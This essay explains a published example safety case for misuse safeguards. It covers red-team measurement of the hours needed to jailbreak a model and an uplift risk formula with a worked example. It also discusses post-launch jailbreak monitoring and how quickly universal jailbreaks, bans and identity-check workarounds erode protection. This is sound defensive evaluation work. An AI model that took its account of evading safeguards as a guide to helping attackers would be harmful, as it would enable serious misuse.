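In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure that obstacle directly. They come from AISI, Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and proposes similar arguments for AI misuse. The safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues is for an imaginary developer whose model could help with a serious attack if it had no safeguards.

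They build on *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2025 and which sets out a five-step process. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing them and responding to the results, including after launch. In the fifth, the developer combines the evidence into an overall argument. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the safety case adds a way to decide how good the test results must be.

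The developer sets the threshold by choosing the greatest expected harm it will accept from the model, for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. It also defines the attacker, who in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

**Measuring effort.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Red teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each red teamer has got the model to fulfil against the hours they spent evading the safeguards. Each answer scores from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives.

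Repeatedly banning red teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

The schedule for fixes needs a similar adjustment. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. A real novice could use only a few answers a day, but a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

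**Estimating how many people would succeed.** The developer combines these results with expert estimates in what the paper calls an uplift model:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk with no model

The average chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. To estimate it for the safeguarded model, the developer starts with the unguarded one. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so he reaches the same chance of success later:

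chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

The paper's printed formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which appears to be a misprint.

**Comparing with the threshold.** The developer releases the model only if the estimated uplift is below the limit.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt one kind of attack, each success causes $100 million in damage, and the developer will accept an uplift of $25 million a year. With the unguarded model, a novice makes one useful request a day.

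Red teamers needed 75 days of work to get 50 requests past the safeguards. They would also have received five bans, each delaying them by five days, which brings the total to 100 days, or two extra days per request. A novice using the safeguarded model therefore needs three days for what would otherwise take one, so after 90 days he has made only 30 days' progress.

| How long novices persist | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no model | Unguarded model | Safeguarded model |
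|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 100 | 0.13 | 2.50 | 0.35 |

The safeguarded model adds 0.35 − 0.13 = 0.22 successes a year, or $22 million in expected damage. This is below the $25 million limit, so the developer can release the model. The unguarded model would add $237 million.

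The margin is small. If a better red team got past the safeguards with one extra day per request instead of two, a novice would make half the progress they would make without safeguards, instead of a third. With chances of success of 0.1% after 15 days and 1.2% after 45, the uplift would rise to $69 million, and the developer would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back.

The formula, like xAI's limit, has no term for false alarms, so the developer would need a separate false-positive budget.

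### Checking after launch

Once a model is released, many more people can look for jailbreaks, and one of them may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after launch, for months if necessary, and to search social media and black markets as attackers would. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

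They chose the month arbitrarily but tested it in a simulation. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at different times, then a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. With the example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold because people still needed time to use the answers, so a month would be short enough in that case. Anthropic's plan to fix most weaknesses in one to ten days would fit within a month, but the weeks or months it allows for harder attacks might not.

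### What hours to a jailbreak mean

This model makes it easier to interpret AISI's published figures on the time experts need, such as the rise from minutes to several hours for biological misuse.

Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes eight hours and an attacker needs 60 answers. If the jailbreak keeps working, the safeguards delay him by one working day, which matters little in a project that takes months. If the developer finds and fixes each jailbreak within a day, and the attacker can use only three answers a day, he needs 20 jailbreaks, which take 160 hours, or 20 working days. The time to the first jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the developer also reports how long jailbreaks keep working.

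A novice working alone would probably need longer than AISI's experts to find a jailbreak. But if someone publishes one, or sells it at a price the novice can afford, the time it took to find no longer provides any protection.

### Objections to the risk model

Red teamers may not resemble real attackers. They work for pay, may get bored and can't break the law. Clymer and colleagues try to make any difference overstate the risk rather than understate it. They would hire people with proven skill, pay bonuses for success, replace those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone with shares in the company. Red teamers can also attempt the easiest requests first and find out immediately whether an answer scored, which real attackers can't do.

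These measures help, but skill is hard to judge in advance. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's red teamers averaged 229 hours for each complete cyber jailbreak, compared with 10 for AISI's. A developer that had relied on OpenAI's figure would have greatly overestimated the effort a skilled attacker needs. The example covers only novices, so a developer would need another argument for criminal groups or governments.

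The effort estimates are also uncertain, because the developer has to extend each curve beyond the hours that red teamers spent. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, including that safeguards don't change which requests a novice makes. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. But they warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

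The estimates of harm can matter more than any test result. In the worked example, if the damage per success were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the uplift would rise to $220 million, nearly nine times the limit, with the same safeguards. Nobody has reliable data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist, so these values come from expert surveys. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer should treat the result with caution if it is very sensitive to such details.

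In the example, the safeguards remove about 91% of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success, because those two values multiply the risk with and without safeguards equally. A developer could defend that percentage more easily than a claim that the remaining risk is below $25 million, but the percentage still depends on the estimates of persistence and success.

The method works least well where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. In that case, only the very beginning of the red-team curve matters, and one lucky jailbreak there can change the estimate greatly. Bans and fixes may also come too late. Clymer and colleagues say a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough against an attack that takes only days, and they leave that problem to future work.
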